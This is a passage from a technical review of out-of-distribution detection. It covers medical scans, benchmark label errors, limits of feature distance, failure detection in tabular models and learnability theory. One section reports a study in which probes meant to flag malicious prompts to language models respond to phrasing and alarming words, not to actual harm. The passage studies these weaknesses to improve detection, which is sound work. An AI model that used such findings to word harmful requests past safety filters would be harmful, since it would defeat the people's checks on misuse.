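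Suppose also that OOD scans average 3 on the old scanner, with the same spread. The detector misses 9% of them. If the new scanner raises their scores by 1 as well, the detector misses only 1%. If the new scanner lowers all scores by 1, false alarms almost disappear, but the detector misses 36% of OOD scans. A downward shift is more dangerous because staff don't notice a drop in alarms the way they notice a surge.

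AUROC is 98% in all three situations, so it can't show the problem. Neither can FPR95, because researchers normally set its threshold on the familiar test inputs. An FPR95 measured this way applies only to a detector whose threshold someone has already adjusted to the new data.

Real shifts can be larger than in this example. Gutbrod and colleagues held out all brain scans from one scanner model and treated them as familiar inputs with a covariate shift. The Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of 96.3% on these scans and a second set, T2-weighted MRI. Since an AUROC can't exceed 100%, the value for the held-out scanner was at least 92.6%. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the new scanner raised them by at least 2 standard deviations. A threshold that flags 5% of scans from the old scanners would then flag at least about two thirds of those from the new one.

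The usual remedy is to recalibrate on local data. The hospital collects familiar scans from the new scanner, scores them and sets the threshold so that 95% of them pass. In the example, the threshold moves from 1.645 to 2.645. Recalibration doesn't require retraining any network, but it has several drawbacks.

Setting a reliable threshold for a new domain takes many local scans. With 100 scans and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, an engineer would set the threshold at about the fifth-highest score, which depends on a handful of scans. The true false-alarm rate would then usually lie between 2% and 9%. With 1,000 scans, it would usually lie between about 4% and 6%. De la Jara and colleagues used 1,000 familiar images to fit their guard and another 1,000 to set its operating threshold. Collecting that many scans of a rare type may take years.

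Someone has to check the local scans before using them to set the threshold, because any unfamiliar scans among them push it up. Suppose 4% are OOD and have scores like those in the example. A threshold that accepts 95% of all local scans then lies about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean score of familiar scans, and the detector misses 18% of OOD scans instead of 9%.

After recalibration, the detector classifies scans from the new scanner as familiar, whether or not the model works on them. The lung nodule model in Vasiliuk and colleagues' study became far less accurate on new CT scanners, so a hospital that recalibrated the detector in that situation would suppress correct warnings. Before changing the threshold, the hospital should have experts check the model's nodule outlines on some of the new scans.

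Moving the threshold also can't remove overlap between familiar and OOD scores, which may occur if the new scanner's noise makes familiar scores vary more. The engineer would then have to re-estimate the means and covariance from local scans, which takes more data than setting a threshold.

### What a learned boundary responds to

A classifier trained on outliers can fail even if the hospital adjusts the classifier's threshold, because it may have learned the wrong difference between outliers and normal inputs. RF-Deep lost much of its lead on near-OOD scans when its training outliers came from other collections. Researchers have examined this failure more directly in language models, where they can rewrite one aspect of an input and keep the rest the same.

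Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, studied probes that classify a prompt as harmless or malicious from the features of its last token. They trained support vector machines, which fit the boundary with the widest margin between two groups. The features came from the last layer of seven transformers from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and the malicious ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sources. The table shows, for the largest model in each family, the share of prompts from new sources that the probes flagged as malicious.

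| Malicious training prompts | Model | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (malicious) | AdvBench (malicious) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | Gemma-3, 27 billion | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| BeaverTailsEval | Llama-3.1, 70 billion | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| BeaverTailsEval | Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 12.4% | 21.0% | 36.2% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | Gemma-3, 27 billion | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | Llama-3.1, 70 billion | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
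| ForbiddenQuestions | Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 5.2% | 2.5% | 6.9% |

With ForbiddenQuestions as the training data, six of the seven probes flagged a larger share of harmless Dolly prompts than of malicious HarmBench prompts. A shifted threshold can't explain this by itself, because if all new prompts scored lower, the malicious ones would still score higher than the harmless ones. The probes may have learned to tell questions from instructions, since Alpaca consists of instructions.

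One of several tests of what the probes respond to used a classifier that only counts words and short phrases. It reached 84% to 100% accuracy on the original data, so wording is enough to separate the datasets. This doesn't show that the probes rely on wording.

In a second, more direct test, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure. For example, a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o then rephrased the prompts without changing their meaning, the probes flagged only 0% to 17%. The phrasing therefore strongly influenced the probes' decisions.

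The probes also reacted to individual words. They wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

When the researchers asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was safe, the models answered correctly on 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in each dataset, so they could tell the difference themselves. Using the first or middle layer instead of the last didn't solve the problem, and larger models within a family did not consistently give better results. Barkley and colleagues found that distance-based detectors improved and converged on larger backbones, but better features can't help a probe that has learned the wrong cue from its training data.

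The training data could include harmless prompts phrased like the malicious ones. A probe that relied on phrasing would then misclassify prompts during training and have to learn another way to separate them. Taking familiar and unfamiliar scans from the same hospital serves the same purpose, because a detector then can't separate them by differences between hospitals.

A distance-based detector could also flag prompts for which a probe's answer is unreliable. When Wang and colleagues plotted the features in two dimensions, prompts from new sources formed clusters separate from the training prompts. A detector could flag these prompts as unfamiliar, but that wouldn't show whether they are harmful, since harmless prompts from new sources are unfamiliar too. The harmless rewritten prompts lay close to the malicious originals, so the detector would not flag them and the probe's mistake would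 go uncorrected.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a filter for prompts to language models, combines the two approaches. It flags unfamiliar prompts by distance, then updates itself to recognise similar ones later. The update needs correct labels for the flagged prompts, and the filter can again learn to separate prompts by phrasing instead of harm. An engineer should therefore test the updated filter on harmless prompts with the same wording and on prompts from the original sources.

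### Familiar inputs in unfamiliar test sets

All of these comparisons depend on datasets labelled as OOD, and the labels are sometimes wrong. De la Jara and colleagues found the same photograph of an igloo in both ImageNet and Places, a collection of scenes that a widely used benchmark treats as far-OOD for ImageNet. The two copies differ only in file compression. A detector that accepts the Places copy as in-distribution is right, but the benchmark counts this as an error.

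Even a small share of such images distorts the results. Suppose 10% of a test's OOD images are actually familiar, and a detector accepts 95% of those and 10% of the true OOD images. Its measured FPR95 is then 18.5% instead of 10%. On the same test, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 95%. Differences between good detectors also shrink, and a method can score better by rejecting familiar images that come from the other collection.

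To look for overlap on a larger scale, the researchers used CLIP features to measure each new image's highest cosine similarity to any of 25,000 stored ImageNet images. At a threshold that accepted 95% of other ImageNet images, 93.7% to 99.3% of the images from four supposedly far-OOD collections also passed.

On the same four collections, MCM had an FPR95 of 42.7% and NegLabel 26.0%, so the images do differ from ImageNet in ways that CLIP's features capture. Similarity to a single nearest neighbour is a poor way to find that difference, so its result doesn't mean that nearly all of the images are familiar. The researchers say that the test doesn't estimate how many images are duplicates.

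Medical datasets rarely share images, but an OOD label can be misleading in other ways. One far-OOD dataset for the surgical classifier consists of 1,000 images of bowel polyps, and only ten of the images show a surgical instrument. The classifier has a "no instrument" class, which is correct for the other 990. Confidently choosing that class for these images lowers a detector's AUROC even though the choice is correct.

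The surgical benchmark has a different problem, because all 427 of its familiar test images come from one operation that the classifier had not seen in training. The smoky images, which serve as the covariate shift, come from that operation and the four training operations. A detector may therefore score a smoky image from a training operation as more familiar than a clear image from the new one. This could help explain why the nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC was only 34.1% on the smoky images, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

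Gutbrod and colleagues did prevent several other problems. They cropped the black borders from one set of surgical videos because a detector could have used them to recognise the videos. They removed instruments that also appear in the training data. For the brain scans, they left out patients whose stroke or tumour lay outside the central region they evaluated, since those scans would be labelled OOD without showing anything unfamiliar in that region.

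An engineer can apply similar checks to a local test set. Comparing pixels finds duplicates, and an expert can review the OOD inputs that the detector rates as most familiar. Recording whether the model answered each OOD input correctly also helps, because the engineer can then report accepted inputs with wrong answers separately from those the model answered correctly.

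## Does distance in feature space mean out-of-distribution?

Even with a correctly labelled benchmark, a detector can measure something other than whether an input is OOD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that having unusual features is different from being OOD, and that no simple fix makes them the same. It objects to logit-based scores for a similar reason, since they measure how unsure a model is about the label.

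### The argument from lost information

The argument concerns networks trained to classify the familiar data, and it has four steps:

1. Training rewards a classifier for features that separate its training classes. The classifier has no reason to learn other features.
2. An OOD input can share the features of a training class, so its vector can lie close to the training vectors.
3. A familiar input can show those features to an unusual degree, so its vector can lie far away.
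4. An input can therefore be OOD without a large distance, and have a large distance without being OOD.

Suppose every input consists of two numbers. The first has mean 2 in the first class and −2 in the second, with a variance of 1 in both. The second number is always close to 0 in the training data. Suppose the network keeps only the first number, since that is enough to tell the classes apart. The input (2, 50) then has a distance of 0 from the first class, although no training input had a second number near 50. The input (8, 0) has a squared distance of (8 − 2)²/1 = 36 from the first class, even if it is a valid but extreme member of that class.

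If the class followed a bell curve, a value of 8 or more would occur about once in a billion cases. But real classes often contain rare subgroups. If one member in a thousand had a value of 8, the variance would rise by only about 0.04, and the Mahalanobis distance would still flag the whole subgroup.

With enough training examples, a nearest-neighbour detector could correct this second error, because it would find other members near 8 and accept the input. But no detector that uses only the network's feature can flag (2, 50) without also flagging (2, 0), because the two inputs have the same feature.

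The first step describes only a tendency, because networks often keep some information they don't need. For example, the chest X-ray networks described earlier still carried signs of a pacemaker in their middle layers. The argument therefore shows that feature distance isn't guaranteed to detect out-of-distribution inputs. How often it fails depends on the network and the inputs.

### How often the features fall short

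In a small experiment, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, with about 95% accuracy. They then used dogs as the OOD data. The network had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, and their features overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 53.7%.

Three classes are an extreme case, so they also tested two convolutional networks and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate the familiar features from the OOD features, and measured its AUROC on held-out images. They treat the gap between that AUROC and 100% as irreducible error, meaning error that no feature-based detector could avoid. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside those 1,000, the oracle could not clearly separate the two groups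 for any of the four networks.

A linear oracle doesn't strictly set such a limit. If familiar inputs have a feature value near 0 and OOD inputs have values near −5 or 5, a linear classifier does no better than guessing, while distance from 0 separates the groups perfectly. The oracle also uses only the last hidden layer, so it can't measure the information in earlier layers.

Li and colleagues next measured how much irrelevant features contribute to the error. They applied PCA to familiar and OOD features together and chose the number of components (32, 64, 128 or 256) that gave the highest AUROC for the Mahalanobis distance. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle, so most of their avoidable error came from directions that didn't help separate the two groups.

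An engineer can't make this selection without OOD examples, and the best selection for one kind of OOD image can be poor for another. On a small vision transformer, using the 32 main components of ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but made detection of textures and iNaturalist photographs much worse.

Logit-based scores failed on many of the same images. The softmax score had an average FPR95 of 66.5% over 14 networks and three OOD datasets. Some in-distribution photographs show several objects, so a model can reasonably be unsure which label to give. Logit-based scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%.

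### Rarity and the likelihood ratio

Even a detector with all the relevant features could mistake a rare familiar input for an OOD one. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single feature that is normally distributed with a variance of 1, and a mean of 0 for familiar inputs and 2 for OOD inputs. The squared distance from the familiar mean is 9 for an input at −3 and 4 for an input at 2, so a distance-based detector treats the input at −3 as more suspicious, even though 2 is the OOD mean.

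The likelihood ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x | ID) is the better score. Here it equals exp(2x − 2), which is about 7.4 at x = 2 and about 0.0003 at x = −3, so the input at −3 is almost certainly in-distribution. Zhang and Wischik likewise argue in *Falsehoods That ML Researchers Believe About OOD Detection* that the likelihood ratio is the principled score, not just a fix for density models that fail.

In this example, the ratio has an AUROC of 92% and the distance 86%. But the ratio requires knowing where OOD inputs lie. If they were centred on −2 instead, a ratio built for +2 would have an AUROC of only 8%, while the distance would still have 86%. The distance is less accurate than a ratio built for one particular kind of OOD input, but it can detect several kinds.

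A more accurate description of the familiar data can make detection worse. Li and colleagues fitted the usual Gaussians with a shared covariance to a ResNet-50's ImageNet features, then gradually shrank the covariance matrix toward the identity matrix. The familiar test data became less probable under the model, but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. Choosing the amount of shrinkage that made held-out familiar data most probable would therefore have led to worse detection. This result comes from one network and one OOD dataset, with far more training images than a hospital would have, so that selection rule may still help when the covariance is poorly estimated.

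### Four replies

One reply is that self-supervised pretraining removes the first step of the argument. A network needs information about the whole image to fill in its hidden parts. In the example, a network that had to predict both numbers would keep both, and (2, 50) would be easy to flag. But (8, 0) would be as far from the class as before, and extra features create more ways for a familiar input to look unusual.

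Li and colleagues address this reply by testing DINOv2, a self-supervised vision transformer. Even for the largest version, the linear oracle had more than 5% error on ImageNet-OOD, and the best of six ordinary detectors did worse than the oracle. Using OOD data to select the most useful components removed much of that difference.

In the same tests, features did improve with model size and more pretraining data, but slowly. On ImageNet-OOD, FPR95 with the softmax score fell from 77.4% for a ResNet-50 to 56.2% for the largest DINOv2 model. Part of such a gain can come from overlap between pretraining and test data. ImageNet-OOD's photographs come from ImageNet-21k, and AUROC jumped for models pretrained on it, although their accuracy on ImageNet barely differed from that of comparable models.

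Barkley and colleagues later found that their detectors improved steadily on larger frozen DINOv3 models, which strengthens the case that good pretraining preserves useful information. This doesn't refute the argument, because the study measured success on particular pairs of datasets and didn't test whether the features retain whatever might distinguish an OOD input nobody has chosen yet. A stronger test would fix the backbone and the detector first, then choose OOD inputs that differ from the familiar ones in a property that was of little use for the pretraining task.

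Training with known outliers can make a network keep information it would otherwise discard, if that information helps distinguish the outliers from the familiar data. In the example, outliers such as (2, 50) would encourage the network to keep the second number, but not a third number that was normal in all the outliers. Li and colleagues found this pattern when they trained a ResNet-18 on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "unfamiliar" class. The network then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

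Training on outliers can also harm the classifier. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and also trained it to make low-confidence predictions on a second set of photographs. Detection of most new classes improved, but accuracy fell by more than 10% on images that showed familiar classes in a different style or with added noise. RF-Deep avoids this problem because it leaves the network frozen, but this also means it can't recover information that the features lack.

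Combining two scores helps only if one captures evidence that the other misses. Distance and logits come from the same feature vector, so neither can flag (2, 50). Li and colleagues standardised the Mahalanobis distance and the softmax score and added them. On textures, the sum beat both scores for some networks, but it had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, which also combines features and logits, was similarly inconsistent. Li and colleagues didn't test combining scores across layers, which can add information because an earlier layer may contain information that the last layer has lost.

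### Unfamiliar inputs and harmful ones

All of this assumes that a detector should find every unfamiliar input. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024) distinguishes this kind of aim, called new-class detection, from failure detection, where the detector should flag inputs the model will get wrong. For a classifier, the two aims agree on inputs from new classes, because any label it gives them is wrong, but they can disagree when only the appearance changes.

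Suppose a lung cancer patient's scan comes from a new scanner, and the model outlines the tumour correctly. A detector meant to find unfamiliar scans should flag this scan, but for a detector meant to find errors, flagging it would be a false alarm. If a scan comes from the usual scanner and the model misses a small tumour, the detector should accept the scan under the first aim but flag it under the second.

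Whether a detector performs well can depend on whether its aim is to find unfamiliar inputs or to find the model's errors. If the new scanner produces 100 scans and the model outlines 92 of them correctly, a detector that flags all 100 has found every unfamiliar scan, but only 8% of the scans it flagged were outlined incorrectly.

Li and colleagues' language test shows the same ambiguity. They took BART, a text transformer trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and gave it sentence pairs based on image captions. All four logit-based scores accepted at least 95% of the pairs at the usual threshold. Li and colleagues count this as a failure, but the captions dataset uses the same three labels as the training data. If BART judges the pairs correctly, its users would have no reason to reject them.

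*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors directly against the second aim. A prior-fitted network, or PFN, is a transformer for data in tables, such as patient records. It uses labelled rows to predict the labels of new rows, without any change to its weights. The study used two PFNs, TabPFN and TabICL, on 14 datasets with a shift. It counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, which happened on seven datasets.

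Their own method, CALD, judges batches of 128 rows:

1. The engineer sets aside some labelled familiar rows, called the anchor, and records the model's predictions for the new batch.
2. A short fine-tuning run changes only the model's last part, the decoder. It trains the decoder to label the anchor correctly and to contradict its earlier predictions for the batch.
3. If the batch resembles the anchor, these two goals conflict, and the loss on the anchor stays high. If the batch lies elsewhere in the feature space, the decoder can meet both goals, and the loss falls.
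4. The engineer repeats the procedure on familiar batches beforehand. An alarm follows if the anchor loss for the new batch is lower than in about 95% of those runs.

The table shows the share of batches that triggered an alarm, which should be low for harmless shifts and high for harmful ones. Accuracy rose by 9.4 points on Adult (income data) and 2.3 on Diabetes (hospital readmissions). It fell by 8.9 points on Camelyon17 (tissue images) and 11.6 on Waterbirds (bird photographs).

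| Detector | Adult (harmless) | Diabetes (harmless) | Camelyon17 (harmful) | Waterbirds (harmful) | Average, 7 harmless | Average, 7 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 43% | 18% | 87% | 64% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 31% | 41% | 40% | 52% | 39% | 65% |
| Nearest neighbours | 100% | 100% | 95% | 97% | 86% | 86% |
| Maximum softmax | 100% | 36% | 97% | 100% | 55% | 95% |
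| CALD with TabPFN | 0% | 92% | 19% | 46% | 53% | 77% |
| CALD with TabICL | 0% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 43% | 95% |

The Mahalanobis distance raised alarms more often for harmless shifts than for harmful ones. Nearest neighbours caught most harmful shifts, but only because they raised an alarm for almost everything. These detectors did respond to real changes in the data, and they would do much better if judged on detecting unfamiliar batches.

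CALD with TabICL had the best balance in the table, though its advantage over the softmax score was moderate. Nguyen and colleagues used known OOD batches to help choose its learning rate for these results, but they report similar average performance with a fixed rate. The boundary between harmless and harmful is also somewhat arbitrary, since accuracy fell by 4.4 and 4.5 points on two of the "harmless" datasets.

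They also prove that no detector based on feature space can perfectly track how much a shift harms accuracy. Suppose a model is wrong in one region of the feature space, which contains 10% of familiar inputs, and right everywhere else. If a new batch moves many inputs from one correct region to another, the features change a lot but accuracy stays at 90%. If the share of inputs in the error region rises from 10% to 20%, accuracy falls to 80%, even though every input lies in a familiar region. Without labels, a detector can't distinguish these two kinds of shift with certainty.

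A hospital can use a method that needs 128 inputs to detect that a new scanner is causing trouble, but not to decide whether to trust one patient's scan. A failure detector is also specific to one model, because an improved model may handle inputs that the old one got wrong. A biologist looking for new species wants to find unfamiliar inputs whether or not the model gets them wrong.

### What familiar data alone can teach

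Li and colleagues criticise particular kinds of detector. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask whether any algorithm could learn to detect OOD inputs from familiar examples alone. Let α be the unknown share of OOD inputs after deployment. The risk of a classifier h, which is its average loss, is then

R_α(h) = (1 − α) · R_in(h) + α · R_out(h)

where R_in is the risk on familiar inputs and R_out the risk on OOD inputs. Detection is learnable if some algorithm comes ever closer to the lowest risk available as the number of familiar training examples grows. It must do so at a guaranteed rate for every combination of familiar and OOD data under consideration.

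Learning the best OOD detector from training examples is impossible if familiar and OOD data overlap and the available classifiers could handle either group perfectly by itself. Suppose one type of image makes up 20% of familiar data and 60% of OOD data, and everything else is easy to separate. If a fraction α of all inputs are OOD, rejecting this type misclassifies 0.2(1 − α) of inputs, and accepting it misclassifies 0.6α. Accepting is therefore better only when α is below 25%. The training examples are the same whether α is above or below that threshold, so no algorithm can learn from them which choice is right.

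AUROC doesn't depend on α, but Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result for it in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. If two possible OOD datasets overlap with different parts of the familiar data, their best rankings differ, and we can't tell from familiar examples which dataset will appear.

The 2022 paper also proves that detection is still not learnable over all non-overlapping pairs when three conditions hold: the set of available classifiers has limited complexity, as with a fixed-size neural network; some classifier in the set accepts infinitely many inputs; and every input is flagged by at least one classifier in the set. OOD inputs could then lie in arbitrarily small gaps between familiar ones, and a fixed-size network can't draw a boundary around every possible gap.

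Detection becomes learnable under stronger assumptions:

- There are only finitely many possible inputs, familiar and OOD inputs don't overlap, and the network is large enough. Digital images meet the first condition, but there are so many possible images (for 224 by 224 pixels in colour, a number with more than 360,000 digits) that the result promises nothing about a realistic training set.
- There are finitely many possible familiar distributions, and for each of them a single classifier is close to the best both at handling the familiar data and at rejecting every OOD distribution under consideration. For bounded inputs, Fang and colleagues prove that this condition is both necessary and sufficient.
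- OOD inputs spread over the whole region that familiar inputs leave free, with a density that is neither extremely high nor extremely low anywhere, and some available classifier makes no errors. The set of classifiers must also have limited complexity.
- A gap of at least some fixed size separates all familiar inputs from all OOD inputs. If the inputs are also bounded and the familiar classes are learnable, the nearest-neighbour detector succeeds with enough data. Every familiar input eventually has training examples closer than the gap, and no OOD input ever does.

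The last case formalizes far-OOD detection and supports using distance for it. But the proof depends on a gap in the space where the detector measures distance, and a network can remove a gap that exists between the inputs. In the earlier example, the inputs (2, 0) and (2, 50) are 50 apart but have identical features.

These theorems are about guarantees over whole families of possible data. They can't be used to predict how well a detector will separate lung scans from kidney scans, and they don't cover detectors that train on known outliers. For near-OOD inputs, which may overlap with the familiar data, Fang and colleagues leave open the conditions for successful detection.
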